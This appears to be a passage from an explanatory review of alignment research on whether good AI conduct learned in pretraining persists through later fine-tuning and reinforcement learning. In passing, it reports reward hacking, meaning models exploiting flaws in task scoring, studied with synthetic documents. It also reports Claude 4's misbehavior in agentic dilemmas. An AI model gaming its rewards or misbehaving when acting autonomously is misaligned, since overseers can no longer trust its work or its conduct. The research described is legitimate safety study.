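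Those figures measure how widely good conduct generalizes, but not how long it lasts. Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvements from training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of admirable AI systems did not fade during later reinforcement learning, and that conduct continued to improve. Further training therefore does not necessarily move a model back toward its earlier behavior, at least when some of it rewards the same values. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and found that the resulting changes in behavior also often survived later training.

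Kutasov and colleagues do think pretraining contributed to Claude 4's misbehavior in these dilemmas. They think its safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, so when it had to act on its own, it fell back on how AI systems behave in pretraining text. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Their explanation is a milder claim than elasticity, because it concerns situations that alignment training didn't cover and doesn't imply that later training undoes the effects of alignment training.

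If pretraining has this much influence, values taught during it should last. Tice and colleagues trained a model on text that included stories of well-behaved AI, and it kept most of its advantage through SFT and DPO. Without a prompt to be harmless, though, it behaved slightly worse after SFT and DPO than before. Adding the stories only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit.

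Seawell and colleagues' animal study suggests that training a value early is not enough to make it last. Its compassion documents also came before SFT, yet 5,000 SFT examples removed much of their effect. The study used only 3,000 of these documents, compared with billions of tokens of stories in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Tice and colleagues' later training also included safety examples, while nothing in Seawell and colleagues' later training supported compassion for animals. A value may therefore last because the model was trained on a lot of text about it or because later training kept reinforcing it. Neither study varied these two factors separately.

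In the animal study, reinforcement learning lowered compassion more than SFT did, with less than a third as many examples. If reinforcement learning can entrench a character, the reward determines which character, and Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that the training could entrench a harmful one.
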